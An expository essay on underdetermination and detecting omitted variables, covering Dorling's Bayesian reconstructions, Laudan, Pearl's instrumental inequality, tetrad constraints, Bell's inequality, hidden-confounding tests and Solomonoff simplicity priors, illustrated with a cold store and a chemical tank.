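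The figures come from a historical case that the philosopher Jon Dorling analysed in 1979. His *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) returns to the case and examines why the calculation gives the result it does. Astronomers had observed that the moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers celebrated a triumph. Adams later found an error in Laplace's calculation, so the observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and gave up the auxiliary assumption that nothing noticeably disturbs the Earth's rotation. Dorling found that this was the rational response, given probabilities of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary assumption.

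In the moon's case, the calculation pointed to an omitted factor. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, and since astronomers used that rotation as their clock, the moon appeared to speed up. In the cold store, the same numbers point away from the omitted factor, because the well-protected belief there is that nothing is missing. The tides also show that a faulty instrument and an omitted variable can be the same problem. Even if a heat meter does read too high, the engineers should still ask why, since sunlight on its casing might be the reason.

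The sensors take most of the blame, and Dorling shows that this depends surprisingly little on whether the engineers trusted them less than the model to begin with. If the engineers start with 0.6 for the model and 0.9 for the sensors, they end with 0.56 for the model and 0.067 for the sensors. If they start with 0.9 for the model and 0.99 for the sensors, they end with 0.75 and 0.165.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that a missing variable is one-fiftieth as likely as a bad sensor to produce the discrepancy. If the two were equally likely to produce it, so that the probability for a missing variable was 0.05 instead of 0.001, belief in the model would fall from 0.9 to 0.78 and belief in the sensors from 0.6 to 0.13. The engineers would reach the same figures if they learned only that the two assumptions could not both be true. The philosopher Michael Strevens later argued for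 separating the effect of learning this from any other effect the evidence has on belief in a theory. In the cold store, the separation shows how much the engineers' continued belief in the model depends on their guess about variables they have not identified.

Dorling had better grounds for his estimate. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew most of the serious rivals to Newton's theory, and nearly all of those rivals also failed to explain the moon's motion. He also set aside some probability for unknown rivals. In the social sciences, by contrast, he says it is usually easy to find plausible rivals that predict the awkward result. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. When they rose, this counted heavily against his theory because other theories had already predicted a rise. A model of how people will behave is more like Marx's theory than Newton's in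 this respect, so its builders should be slower to blame their instruments.

Not everyone accepts Dorling's reconstruction as a solution to Duhem's problem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had described how scientists protect the core of a theory by blaming its auxiliary assumptions, and he conceded that they could defend any core this way. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, reports that Bayesians claimed to answer the questions he left open. She nicknamed the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem". Hartmann (2024) doubts that it would have impressed Lakatos as history, although he defends Bayesian methods as a guide to scientific reasoning. Anyone who already knows which assumption scientists blamed can choose probabilities that justify their choice. An engineer can't choose probabilities this way, because nobody yet knows which assumption is at fault.

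The calculation does show that people can hold on to a false belief without being stubborn. Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that people can rationally keep a belief despite contrary evidence when they can partly blame an auxiliary assumption for the mismatch. Psychologists often explain this resistance to evidence by mental shortcuts or wishful thinking, but on his account it can also come from sound reasoning. A careful team with no wish to deceive itself could therefore overlook the sunlight.

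### Checking the sensors independently

The engineers can correct their mistake by checking the meter against another instrument that works on a different principle. If the check proves beyond doubt that the meter is sound, the probability that the model is complete falls to zero, because a complete model and sound sensors could not have produced the discrepancy.

Real checks are less certain. Suppose a working meter passes the check 99 times in 100 and a faulty one passes once in 100. After one pass, belief in the sensors rises from 0.003 to about 0.23, and belief in the model falls to about 0.69. After a second pass, in an independent check of the same quality, belief in the sensors is about 0.97 and belief in the model about 0.03. The engineers may therefore still favour the wrong explanation after one pass, but a second is enough to reverse their view.

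The second check must be able to fail for different reasons from the first. Two meters of the same make in the same sunny corner may share a fault. Taking more readings with the original meter doesn't help either if the suspected fault is constant, because if the meter reads 200 watts too high, every new reading will contain the same error.

Dorling gives an example from quantum physics. Holt and Clauser tested quantum theory against local hidden-variable theories, which add unseen properties to particles and rule out certain correlations that quantum theory predicts. Holt did not find the correlations. Clauser examined Holt's apparatus, found nothing wrong with it, and got the same result when he used it. But he did find the correlations with his own apparatus, which differed in apparently minor details.

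In Dorling's reconstruction, both men at first considered quantum theory slightly less likely than its rivals, with a probability of 0.45, and trusted Holt's apparatus more than Clauser's. Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory to 0.14. Clauser's preliminary result then raises it to 0.89, and confidence in Holt's apparatus falls to about 0.07, because far more faults could hide a real correlation than could produce a false one. When two sensors disagree, an engineer can likewise ask which one has a plausible fault that would produce its reading, rather than believing the one with the better reputation.

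A sensor check does not rule out every wrong explanation. In the cold store, both meters may agree on 2,200 watts, and the engineers may then blame the insulation and raise their estimate of the leak to 110 watts per degree. To expose that mistake, they have to vary either the temperature difference or the sunlight while holding the other constant. Varying the sunlight would be more informative, but they are unlikely to try it unless somebody suspects that sunlight matters.

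Scientists or engineers may rule out the ordinary explanations for a discrepancy and still not know what is missing. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. According to Dorling, the result matched the prediction except for a factor of 2. The calculation was so simple that an error was unlikely, and physicists could hardly imagine a disturbance that would explain the difference. They still accepted the result as strong support for the theory, because rival theories made it far less probable, and they attributed the factor of 2 to an unknown cause. Nobody dismissed the discrepancy as noise, but physicists could not work out from it what their theory lacked. Relativistic quantum mechanics later supplied the explanation.

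### Which revisions are reasonable

Duhem's and Quine's arguments concern the revisions that logic permits, including unreasonable ones. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that philosophers have drawn drastic conclusions from these arguments by treating every logically possible revision as reasonable. He argues that if any theory could reasonably survive any evidence, belief in a flat earth would be as sound as belief in a round one.

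Laudan separates four relations that a theory may have to the evidence. It may be compatible with the evidence, logically imply it, explain it or be supported by it. Compatibility is easy to achieve, because people can always drop auxiliary assumptions until the theory no longer implies the failed prediction. It is much harder to find new assumptions that, together with the theory, imply the observations, and Laudan points out that nobody has proved that suitable ones always exist. Even if they did, it might be unreasonable to prefer the repaired theory to a rival.

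As Laudan argues, an assumption usually helps to explain and support other things, so dropping it weakens them too. If the engineers decide that the heat meter is unsound, they can no longer use its earlier readings as evidence for the model. They might reply that the meter failed only recently, but then they should have evidence for this, such as a sudden jump in its readings. Without such evidence, rejecting the unfavourable readings and keeping the favourable ones is unreasonable by any ordinary standard.

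Laudan's argument helps less in choosing between a faulty meter, poor insulation and a missing variable, since all three are reasonable explanations of 200 extra watts. He also says that people can rationally keep a theory if the reasons for it are at least as strong as the reasons for any known rival, and he declines to count rivals that nobody has thought of. If nobody has thought of sunlight, the engineers can meet this standard with the adjusted leak and still lose the vaccines.

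The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply to Laudan on Quine's behalf. The principles people use to judge which revisions are reasonable are themselves beliefs in the web, so people can revise them too. Each new web may then be reasonable by its own standards, and Laudan cannot take the present standards for granted.

Similarly, suppose an engineering team investigates any residual larger than three standard deviations. When one reaches four, someone may argue that the measurements are noisier than the team had thought and propose raising the limit to five, which would leave nothing to investigate. If the team writes down the limit before the tests, reviewers can see that it has changed and ask for independent evidence about the noise, though a written limit doesn't prove that three was the right choice.

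Beyond this, the Quinean reply gives the engineers little guidance. A doubt about all standards of good reasoning, like the doubt raised by Descartes's demon, is no reason to choose one repair over another. It also doesn't show what settles the choice. Some sociologists of science hold that social and political interests settle it, but the encyclopedia notes that underdetermination alone does not establish this. A supplier with a delivery date has an obvious motive for blaming the meter, but only evidence about that supplier could show that the motive affected its decision.

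A runtime monitor can trigger a fallback without anyone knowing which assumption failed. Someone must then decide when to return the system to normal use. If the engineers replace a working meter and restart the cooler, the model will still have no variable for sunlight.

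## Mathematical results on when unmeasured variables leave traces

The cold-store model has no term for sunlight, but sunlight still affects the engineers' measurements because it adds 200 watts to the cooler's load. So engineers can sometimes detect a factor that their model omits. Researchers in statistics and causal inference have proved several results about when this is possible and when even a strong unmeasured influence stays hidden.

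### Causal graphs and missing arrows

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Some points may stand for unmeasured variables. A graph can be tested because of the arrows it leaves out. Suppose a graph of a house has an arrow from the weather to the thermostat setting and another from the setting to the gas bill, but none directly from the weather to the bill. The graph implies that on days with the same setting, knowing the weather doesn't help predict the bill. Statisticians call this a *conditional independence*. In a real house the weather does help, because a colder day takes more gas at the same setting, so a year of bills would refute the graph.

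Pearl (1995) points out in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* that passive observation can never refute a *complete graph*, which has an arrow between every pair of variables. For any data, some choice of effects for the arrows will reproduce them.

A complete graph can therefore fit the data even when it omits a relevant variable. Suppose a farmer spreads more fertiliser on fields with better soil, and nobody records the soil. If everything is measured as a difference from its average, fertiliser equals soil quality plus a random amount, and yield equals fertiliser plus soil quality plus another random amount. Soil quality and the two random amounts are independent and follow the same normal distribution. On average, a field with one more unit of fertiliser then has soil half a unit better, so it yields 1.5 units more. Records from any number of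 fields will look exactly as if the soil made no difference and each unit of fertiliser added 1.5 units of yield, when it really adds 1.

The soil affects the yield of every field, but it leaves the same trace in the records as a stronger fertiliser would. The farmer can discover the mistake only by spreading fertiliser without regard to the soil and finding that each extra unit adds less than the records suggested. A learned world model flexible enough to fit any pattern among its variables has the same weakness. A model that permits fewer relations is easier to refute, so its builders have more chances to notice an omission.

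### The instrumental inequality

Some graphs with an unmeasured variable imply no conditional independence among the measured ones but are still testable. Pearl's main example has three measured variables, Z, X and Y. Z affects X, X affects Y, and an unmeasured variable U may affect both X and Y. Z affects Y only through X and is independent of U. Statisticians call such a Z an *instrument*. In a clinical trial, Z might be the treatment that researchers assign to a patient, X the treatment the patient takes, and Y the result.

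Suppose the cold store's cooler has two speeds and two control programs. Each morning an engineer tosses a coin to choose program A (Z = 0) or program B (Z = 1). X is 1 if the cooler runs at high speed that day, and Y is 1 if the vaccines stay cold. The engineers believe the program affects the vaccines only through the cooler's speed. Their model allows any number of unmeasured factors, such as sunlight or an open door, to affect both the speed and the vaccines.

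Over many days with program A, the cooler ran at high speed and the vaccines stayed cold on 70 per cent of days, so P(X=1, Y=1 | Z=0) = 0.7. With program B, the cooler ran at high speed and the vaccines got too warm on 60 per cent of days, so P(X=1, Y=0 | Z=1) = 0.6.

This is impossible under the engineers' assumptions. Whatever the unmeasured factors are, they determine whether the vaccines would stay cold on a given day if the cooler ran at high speed. A day is easy if they would stay cold and hard if they would get too warm. At least 70 per cent of the program A days were easy, and at least 60 per cent of the program B days were hard. Because a coin toss chose the program, the proportions of easy and hard days should be the same for both programs, apart from chance. At least 70 per cent of all days would then be easy and at least 60 per cent would be hard, for an impossible total of at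 least 130 per cent.

Pearl's *instrumental inequality* generalises this argument. For each value x,

Σ_y max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1.

To apply it, we fix a value of x, find the value of z that makes the combination of x and y most common for each outcome y, and add up those probabilities. In the cold store, the sum for x = 1 is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The proof puts no restriction on U, which may stand for one unmeasured factor or thousands. The violation therefore rules out every model with this structure, including models with variables that nobody has thought of.

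The engineers now know that their assumed structure is wrong, but they can't tell from the figures what is missing. The program may affect the vaccines by another route, or something may affect both the choice of program and the vaccines. If they trust that the coin alone decided the program, they can rule out the second explanation, but they still have to find the other route. Program B might switch on a defrosting heater or open a vent, and either could produce the same figures.

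Data that satisfy the inequality prove much less. If the two figures were 0.5 and 0.4, their sum of 0.9 would satisfy it, but program B might still run the heater. Pearl presents the inequality as a way to screen out very bad instruments, but says it won't catch them all.

An extra assumption makes the test stricter. Suppose program B never makes the cooler run more slowly than program A would have on the same day. Days with both high speed and cold vaccines must then be at least as common under B as under A. If they make up 50 per cent of days under A and 30 per cent under B, the data fail this condition even though they can satisfy the original inequality. But a false extra assumption is now a third possible explanation for the failure.

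The test also needs X to have separate values, such as the cooler's two speeds. Pearl conjectured that if X is continuous, this structure can reproduce any data, and he proved it for some special cases. Rounding a variable-speed cooler's speeds to "high" and "low" wouldn't make the test valid, because the program could still affect the vaccines by changing the speed within the "high" range.

### Constraints that independence tests miss

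An unmeasured variable can also leave an exact equation among the measured ones. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Tian and Pearl, 2002) explains an example that Verma and Pearl found in 1990. In a medical version, a first drug (A) affects whether a patient's symptoms ease (B). Doctors look only at the symptoms when they decide whether to give a second drug (C), which affects recovery (D). The patient's general health (U), which nobody measures, affects both the symptoms and recovery. The first drug has no direct effect on recovery.

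Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail. On the second drug, 80 per cent of robust patients and 20 per cent of frail patients recover.

| | With the first drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients whose symptoms ease | 100% | 80% |
| Frail patients whose symptoms ease | 60% | 20% |
| All patients whose symptoms ease | 80% | 50% |
| Recovery on the second drug if symptoms eased | 57.5% | 68% |
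| Recovery on the second drug if they did not | 20% | 32% |
| Average of the two recovery rates, weighted by how many patients' symptoms ease | 50% | 50% |

The first drug has no direct effect on recovery, but it looks harmful because patients who took it do worse in both rows for recovery. The drug eases the symptoms of many frail patients, who lower the recovery rate among patients whose symptoms eased. The patients whose symptoms it does not ease are all frail. The weighted averages are equal, as they would be for any other numbers that fit the graph.

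The sum Σ_b P(d | a, b, c) P(b | a) does not depend on a. The graph implies that P(d | a, b, c) P(b | a) equals Σ_u P(b | a, u) P(d | c, u) P(u). When this is summed over b, the terms P(b | a, u) add up to 1, leaving Σ_u P(d | c, u) P(u), which does not contain a.

If the first drug also damaged the liver and made recovery less likely, the two averages would usually differ. A test of conditional independence would not detect this, because the graphs with and without a direct arrow from the first drug to recovery imply the same independence. In both, the choice of second drug is independent of the first drug among patients with the same symptoms. Tian and Pearl give a systematic procedure for finding such equations in larger graphs. It groups the measured variables that share unmeasured causes and calculates a factor for each group from the data. If a formula for a factor contains a variable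 that the factor can't depend on according to the graph, the data must satisfy a testable equation.

In the medical example, the doctors could discover the liver damage without having a variable for it only because they assumed in their graph that the first drug had no direct effect on recovery. If they had drawn an arrow for that effect as a precaution, the data could not have contradicted their graph.

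### Detecting a common cause from its effects

When several measured variables share an unmeasured cause, the way they vary together can reveal it. Suppose the cold-store engineers put temperature sensors on the roof, the door, a pipe and the loading ramp. One unit of sunshine raises the four readings by 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees respectively, and each sensor has its own independent noise. The *covariance* of two readings measures how far they rise and fall together. If sunshine has a variance of 1, the covariance of two readings is the product of their sensitivities to sunshine, so it is 1 × 2 = 2 for the roof and door and 3 × 4 = 12 for the pipe and ramp. The product of these two covariances is 24. The other two ways of pairing the sensors give the same product, with 3 × 8 when the roof is paired with the pipe and 4 × 6 when it is paired with the ramp.

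These equalities are called *tetrad constraints*. If the roof and the door shared one unmeasured cause while the pipe and the ramp shared another, related one, usually only one of the three equalities would hold. In *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2003) used such patterns to build an algorithm that sorts measured variables into groups and assigns an unmeasured cause to each, without being given the number of causes in advance.

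The algorithm assumes that each measured variable depends linearly on its causes. It also needs at least three *pure* indicators for each unmeasured cause, meaning measured variables that are connected to one another and to the other unmeasured causes only through that cause. In simulations with exactly three pure indicators per cause, the algorithm missed between 28 and 45 per cent of the unmeasured causes on average. With four, it missed at most 7 per cent. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 5,000 made much less difference than adding the fourth indicator. An engineer who suspects a missing variable may therefore gain more from adding another kind of sensor than from taking more readings with the existing ones.

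The algorithm returns an unlabelled cause and a list of the sensors it affects, so somebody has to recognise the cause as sunlight. That label can be wrong. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, warn that a model with a single unmeasured cause may fit the covariances well even if that cause does not explain how the indicators relate to other variables. They derive a further test for this. If cloud is connected with the four sensors only through sunshine, it must change their readings in proportion to their sensitivities to sunshine. For example, if the door is twice as sensitive as the roof and the roof is 2 degrees cooler on cloudy days, the door must be 4 degrees cooler. If only the roof is cooler, something else is involved, such as rain.

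VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to a questionnaire on satisfaction with life. Researchers usually average its answers and treat the result as a measure of one underlying quantity. The way the separate answers related to later deaths gave strong evidence against that interpretation. As with the instrumental inequality, the rejection doesn't show which structure is right.

### Bell's inequality

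Pearl compares his inequality with a famous one in physics, which John Bell published in 1964. Bell's result shows how measurements can rule out a whole class of unmeasured variables. In the version that most experimenters use, two distant laboratories each receive one particle of a pair. Each laboratory chooses between two measurements, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose that the particles carry unmeasured properties from their common source, and that these settle the result of every possible measurement in advance. Call the results A and A′ in the first laboratory and B and B′ in the second. Then

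AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the reverse is true. The total is therefore 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Nobody can make both measurements on the same particle, but experimenters can estimate the average of each of the four products from different pairs. Quantum theory predicts that suitable measurements give a total of 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments have repeatedly given values above 2.

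The argument assumes that the result in one laboratory doesn't depend on which measurement the other one chooses, that the choices of measurement are unrelated to the particles' unmeasured properties, and that each measurement has a single definite result. If the value is above 2, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the value doesn't identify which. Physicists can keep unmeasured properties if they give up the first assumption, as David Bohm did in a theory that makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics. So these experiments don't rule out all hidden variables. They also don't count against a property that never affects any measurement, since adding one would leave all four averages unchanged.

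### Recent tests for hidden confounding

Medical researchers often worry about *hidden confounding*, in which an unmeasured factor affects both who gets a treatment and how patients fare. The farmer's soil poses the same problem. It could not be detected in records from one farm under one policy, and several recent tests address this limit by comparing data from different places.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, use data from many *environments*, such as hospitals. For each hospital, they fit one equation for who gets the treatment and another for how patients fare. They assume that the way doctors choose treatments varies across hospitals independently of the way patients respond. If patients in some hospitals are sicker than their records show, doctors there may treat more of them, and more of them may die.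 The coefficients of the two equations will then tend to rise and fall together across hospitals. To test whether this pattern is stronger than chance would explain, Karlsson and Krijthe repeatedly resample the patients and shuffle which treatment equation goes with which outcome equation.

The method works only if the doctors' choices or the distribution of the confounder differs between hospitals. Karlsson and Krijthe tested it on simulated data from 100 environments with 100 people in each, and repeated every simulation 250 times. They also ran an alternative test, which assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics and the same treatment would fare equally well everywhere.

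| Test and conditions | Alarms without a confounder | Alarms with a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Their test, with equations of the right shape | 0–6% | 100% |
| Their test, with straight lines fitted to curved data | 62–65% | 53–60% |
| The rival test, on straight-line data that break its assumption | 81% | 86% |

The test works very well with the right equations, but with the wrong ones it raises an alarm slightly less often when there is a confounder than when there is none. An alarm is then no evidence of a confounder. This is another case of holist underdetermination. Karlsson and Krijthe acknowledge that an alarm counts against several assumptions taken together, and that a hidden confounder is only one possible explanation.

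Randomised trials can remove some of this ambiguity because they rule out confounding. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) proposes comparing trials with one another first. If patients with the same recorded characteristics benefit by different amounts in different trials, some unrecorded factor probably changes the treatment's effect and is more common in some places than in others. If the trials agree, researchers can then compare them with observational studies. A difference at that stage would point to confounding or to an effect that varies between settings.

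Armendariz and Huber point out that this approach can miss an unmeasured factor that changes the effect of a treatment but has the same distribution at every site. They use the example of a large trial of aspirin after a stroke, with each country as a site. If an unrecorded gene made aspirin work better and were equally common in every country, the comparison would miss it. They consider this less likely when sites differ greatly in their institutions, location or period, which is a good reason to choose dissimilar sites.

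*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for hidden confounding that can be used when data come from only one environment, such as a single site. The test fits a curve to the outcome twice, the second time giving more weight to observations with large values of the treatment and the recorded characteristics. If the two fits differ significantly, the test reports confounding. In simulations with 1,000 observations, it detected more than 95 per cent of confounders with a strength of at least 1 on the paper's scale, and gave no false alarms. However, each setting had only 30 repetitions, so by the rule of three the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. At a strength of 0.25, the test distinguished confounded from unconfounded data about as well as chance.

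Chen and colleagues state that with unlimited data the two fits agree only if there is no hidden confounder, but this can't be true in general. Both fits estimate the average outcome for each combination of treatment and recorded characteristics. If the chosen family of curves contains that average, the fits will agree whether or not there is a confounder. In the farmer's records, for example, the average yield lies on a straight line with a slope of 1.5, so both fits would find that line and the test would not detect a confounder. The test can detect a confounder only if the confounder gives the average a shape that the chosen curves can't match. The simulations favoured detection in this respect because their default noise was not normally distributed.

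### Inactive factors and effects that cancel

All these methods work only if the factor is active in the data. The proof about inert factors applies to all of them, so none would detect the storage tank's contaminant at 20 to 70 °C. Comparing environments helps only if the factor is active in at least one of them. Data from a hundred factories that all keep their tanks below 70 °C would be no better for detecting the contaminant than data from one.

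The main practical advantage of using several environments, such as tanks in factories with different suppliers, is that nobody has to guess in advance which difference will matter. The name of the factory or hospital is a proxy for everything that differs there.

Many methods also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that independences in the data come from missing arrows, not from effects that happen to cancel. Silva and colleagues need this assumption because their algorithm relies on equalities that could hold by coincidence. Testing the instrumental inequality doesn't require faithfulness, because a violation of the inequality contradicts the assumed structure.

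The usual defence of faithfulness is that if the strengths of two effects are unrelated and can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that they cancel exactly is zero. The defence is weaker in practice, because effects that nearly cancel can leave a trace too small to detect with a realistic amount of data. It is weakest for control systems, which people design to cancel disturbances.

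The cooler in the cold store is such a system. If the engineers had recorded only the indoor air temperature, they would have seen almost no trace of sunlight until the load exceeded the cooler's limit, because the cooler would have removed the extra heat. They had a chance to notice the problem earlier only because they also recorded how much heat the cooler was removing, which rises whenever it compensates for the sun.

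## Simplicity priors and what they can justify

The storage tank's contaminant, unlike the sunlight on the cold store, leaves no trace between 20 and 70 °C, so tests in that range don't change the engineers' opinion about it. Someone could accept this and still argue that the engineers should strongly prefer the model without the contaminant from the start, because it is simpler.

Scientists rely on such preferences all the time. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, repeats an example from the philosopher Clark Glymour. If we replace "force" everywhere in Newton's mechanics with "force 1 plus force 2", and give neither part any effect of its own, the new theory fits every observation as well as Newton's but assumes more for no benefit. Carrier treats choices between such theories as evidence of what scientists value besides agreement with the data, including parsimony,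 a preference for assuming no more than necessary.

The reply is strong because people need some preference of this kind. Countless rules fit any set of readings but give different predictions for later ones. An engineer who expects tomorrow's pressure readings to follow today's formula has already set most of those rules aside, and needs a reason to treat the contaminant differently.

But dropping the contaminant changes what the model predicts at 85 °C, while dropping the second force is safe because splitting the force never changes a prediction.

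### Description length and Solomonoff's prior

A *simplicity prior* gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions a higher probability before anyone sees the data. To apply one, the engineers can write each model as a computer program that produces the model's predictions. The model's *description length* is the number of bits in the shortest such program.

Suppose somebody writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of producing a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), so a model that needs k extra bits starts with 2^(−k) times the probability of the shorter one. That ratio is about 1 in 1,000 for ten extra bits and about 1 in a million for twenty.

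The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended this idea in 1964 to all programs at once. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, gives the definition. Let U be a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and let σ be a sequence of bits that records the data. The prior probability of σ is

Q_U(σ) = Σ_ρ 2^(−|ρ|),

where |ρ| is the length of ρ in bits, and the sum covers every program ρ that makes U print a sequence beginning with σ, leaving out programs that merely add bits to one already in the sum. To predict whether the next bit will be b, we divide Q_U(σb) by Q_U(σ).

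This amounts to a weighted average of the predictions of every hypothesis that a computer can at least approximate. It seems to need no fixed vocabulary, because a program can track any internal quantity, whether or not people have a name for it. Some program in the average predicts that the pressure will rise sharply at temperatures above 80 °C, even if no engineer has ever thought of a contaminant. If the pressure does rise that way, that program's share of the average will grow very quickly.

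Solomonoff also proved a limit on the prediction errors. If a predictor gives probability p to what then happens, its penalty is −log₂ p bits. Suppose the true hypothesis is in the average, with weight w. Then the expected total penalty of Solomonoff's method is at most −log₂ w bits more than that of a predictor who knew the true hypothesis, however long the series of predictions.

For a contaminant with a weight of one in 2²⁰, this limit is 20 bits, which is enough to allow one disaster. The first time the tank passes 80 °C, the method gives a burst a probability of about one in a million, so it incurs a loss of about 20 bits when the tank bursts. It predicts perfectly after that, so the theorem holds even though the engineers have lost the tank.

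No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, for a reason the philosopher Hilary Putnam found in 1963. For any program that predicts bits, a computer can generate a sequence that the program will never learn to predict. It does this by always choosing a next bit to which the program gives a probability of no more than one half. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that every learning method people can use has restrictive assumptions. This applies to any world model that an AI system learns from data.

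Another limit is that, even with unlimited computing power, the method predicts only what its input records. If the input contains temperature, flow and pressure, the average will include programs with every kind of hidden cause, but none of them will predict anything about the vapour that harms workers' lungs. Solomonoff's prior removes the need to list causes in advance, but someone still has to choose what to measure.

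### Adding up many unlikely factors

Even if each factor has a low probability of being omitted, the probability that the model omits at least one can be high. The table shows how these probabilities add up if we take each factor's penalty as its probability.

| Extra bits for each factor | One factor | 1,000 factors together | 1,000,000 factors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | up to 98% | up to 100% |
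| 20 | about 1 in a million | up to about 1 in 1,000 | up to 95% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | up to about 1 in a million | up to about 1 in 1,000 |

These are upper limits because some factors may occur together. If a million factors at 20 bits each are independent, the probability that at least one exists is about 61 per cent.

The engineers therefore need to know how many candidates there are, and they can't determine this from description length alone. Suppose a programmer designs a code for tank models in which one bit shows whether the basic model is complete. If it isn't, another 19 bits identify the missing factor. Each factor takes 20 bits to encode and has a probability of about one in a million. But 19 bits can identify 524,288 factors, and their probabilities add up to exactly one half.

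Another programmer might mark an incomplete model with ten bits instead of one. Each factor would then take 29 bits, and the total probability of incomplete models would fall to 1 in 1,024. Both codes penalise every added factor and differ only in how much probability they assign to incomplete models. The programmers chose that amount before looking at any tank.

Defenders of simplicity can fairly reply that most omitted factors are harmless. A dye in the liquid may take as many bits to describe as a contaminant, but it won't burst the tank. If only one in a thousand of the half-million factors is dangerous, the first programmer's total falls from one half to about 1 in 2,000. But the estimate of one in a thousand has to come from knowledge of liquids and tanks, because we can't tell from a program's length whether the factor it describes is dangerous.

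Some Bayesians have tried to derive a preference for simplicity without assuming one. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, explains their argument and why he rejects it. In the tank example, the engineers would give clean and contaminated liquid a probability of one half each. If the liquid is contaminated, the reaction might start in any of ten equal temperature bands between 20 and 120 °C, so each band gets one twentieth. Clean runs up to 70 °C rule out five bands, leaving the clean model ten times as probable as a reaction starting in any one of the other five.

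Kelly objects that this advantage comes from how the engineers divided the probabilities at the start. Before the first run, the clean model was ten times as probable as each band. If they had given the clean model and each of the ten bands a probability of one eleventh, the clean model would now be only as probable as each remaining band, and contamination would have a probability of five in six. Even with the original division, the five remaining bands together have half the probability of the clean model, so contamination has a probability of one in three.

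### How the ranking depends on the language

The length of a description also depends on its language. Goodman's best-known example uses the invented word *grue*. An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. *Bleen* is the same with the colours exchanged. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than any full statement that they are all grue. But somebody who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to explain "green", which would mean grue if first examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

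Kelly points out that instruments can have the same effect as words. If a colour meter records 0 for green and 1 for blue, green emeralds produce only zeros. If it records 0 for grue and 1 for bleen, the same emeralds produce zeros until 2050 and ones afterwards.

The problem can arise without strange words, as in the tank example. Suppose a company mostly handles reactive liquids, and the standard tank model in its software includes a heat-releasing reaction above 80 °C. Its engineers need an extra line of code to switch the reaction off, so the model with the contaminant is shorter for them.

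The usual reply is the *invariance theorem*. One universal machine can run a translator for another's programs, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions on the two machines never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described. This constant hardly matters for a gigabyte of data. But the description lengths of the two tank models differ by only about 20 bits, and even a one-kilobyte translator is about 8,000 bits long. The theorem therefore allows a change of machine to reverse the ranking.

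Two sensible languages will often disagree by far less than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Sterkenburg notes that the difference between two machines on a given sequence can be "literally anything". Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective machine but, according to Sterkenburg's earlier paper, eventually accepted the choice of machine as a subjective way of putting prior information into the method.

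For many questions, the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates, which is the standard defence of subjective priors. This defence fails for inert factors, because if two engineers disagree about the contaminant, no number of runs below 70 °C will bring their views closer together.

Some defenders appeal instead to the proof that Solomonoff's method works, but Sterkenburg shows that their argument is circular. They argue that favouring simplicity leads to the truth because the method favours simple sequences and its predictions converge on the truth whenever a computable process generates the data. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that Solomonoff's predictors, taken over all universal machines, are exactly the weighted averages that give positive weight to every hypothesis a computer can approximate, using weights that a computer can also approximate. The predictions converge because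 the weights are positive, however large or small they are.

A prior that gives the contaminant a probability of one half would therefore have the same guarantee of convergence, and it would also count as a Solomonoff prior for some machine. The convergence proof gives the engineers no reason to prefer a probability of one in a million.

The engineers could reasonably answer that they will use the ordinary language of physics and chemistry, whose terms have long worked well. That is much better than choosing a language at random, but it relies on what physicists and chemists have learned about the world. A contaminant that chemists already know well may deserve a high probability even if it takes many bits to describe.

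### Choosing a model to work with

Engineers always have to work with some model, and the case for simplicity is much better when they are choosing one. One reason is that estimating a small effect from noisy data can produce more error than ignoring it. Suppose that opening the cold store's door adds 10 watts to the cooler's load on average. The engineers know the load with the door closed, and they have 25 readings with it open, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 100 watts. Estimating the effect from these readings gives an average squared error of 100²/25 = 400, while ignoring the door gives only 10² = 100.

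Researchers with little data can predict better, on average, with a model that leaves out a real effect. Kelly makes the same point about researchers who somehow receive the true theory. If that theory has many adjustable parameters and they have little data, a theory that is too simple may give them better predictions.

This reason applies only to conditions like those in which the engineers collected the data. An inert factor has no effect under those conditions, so leaving it out always improves the calculation, no matter how large its effect is elsewhere.

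Ockham's razor is the advice to choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Kelly looks for a reason to follow this advice that has to do with finding the true theory. He denies that the razor can indicate the truth directly, because it gives the same answer whether the truth is simple or complicated. He compares using it that way to reading the temperature from a thermometer with no mercury in it.

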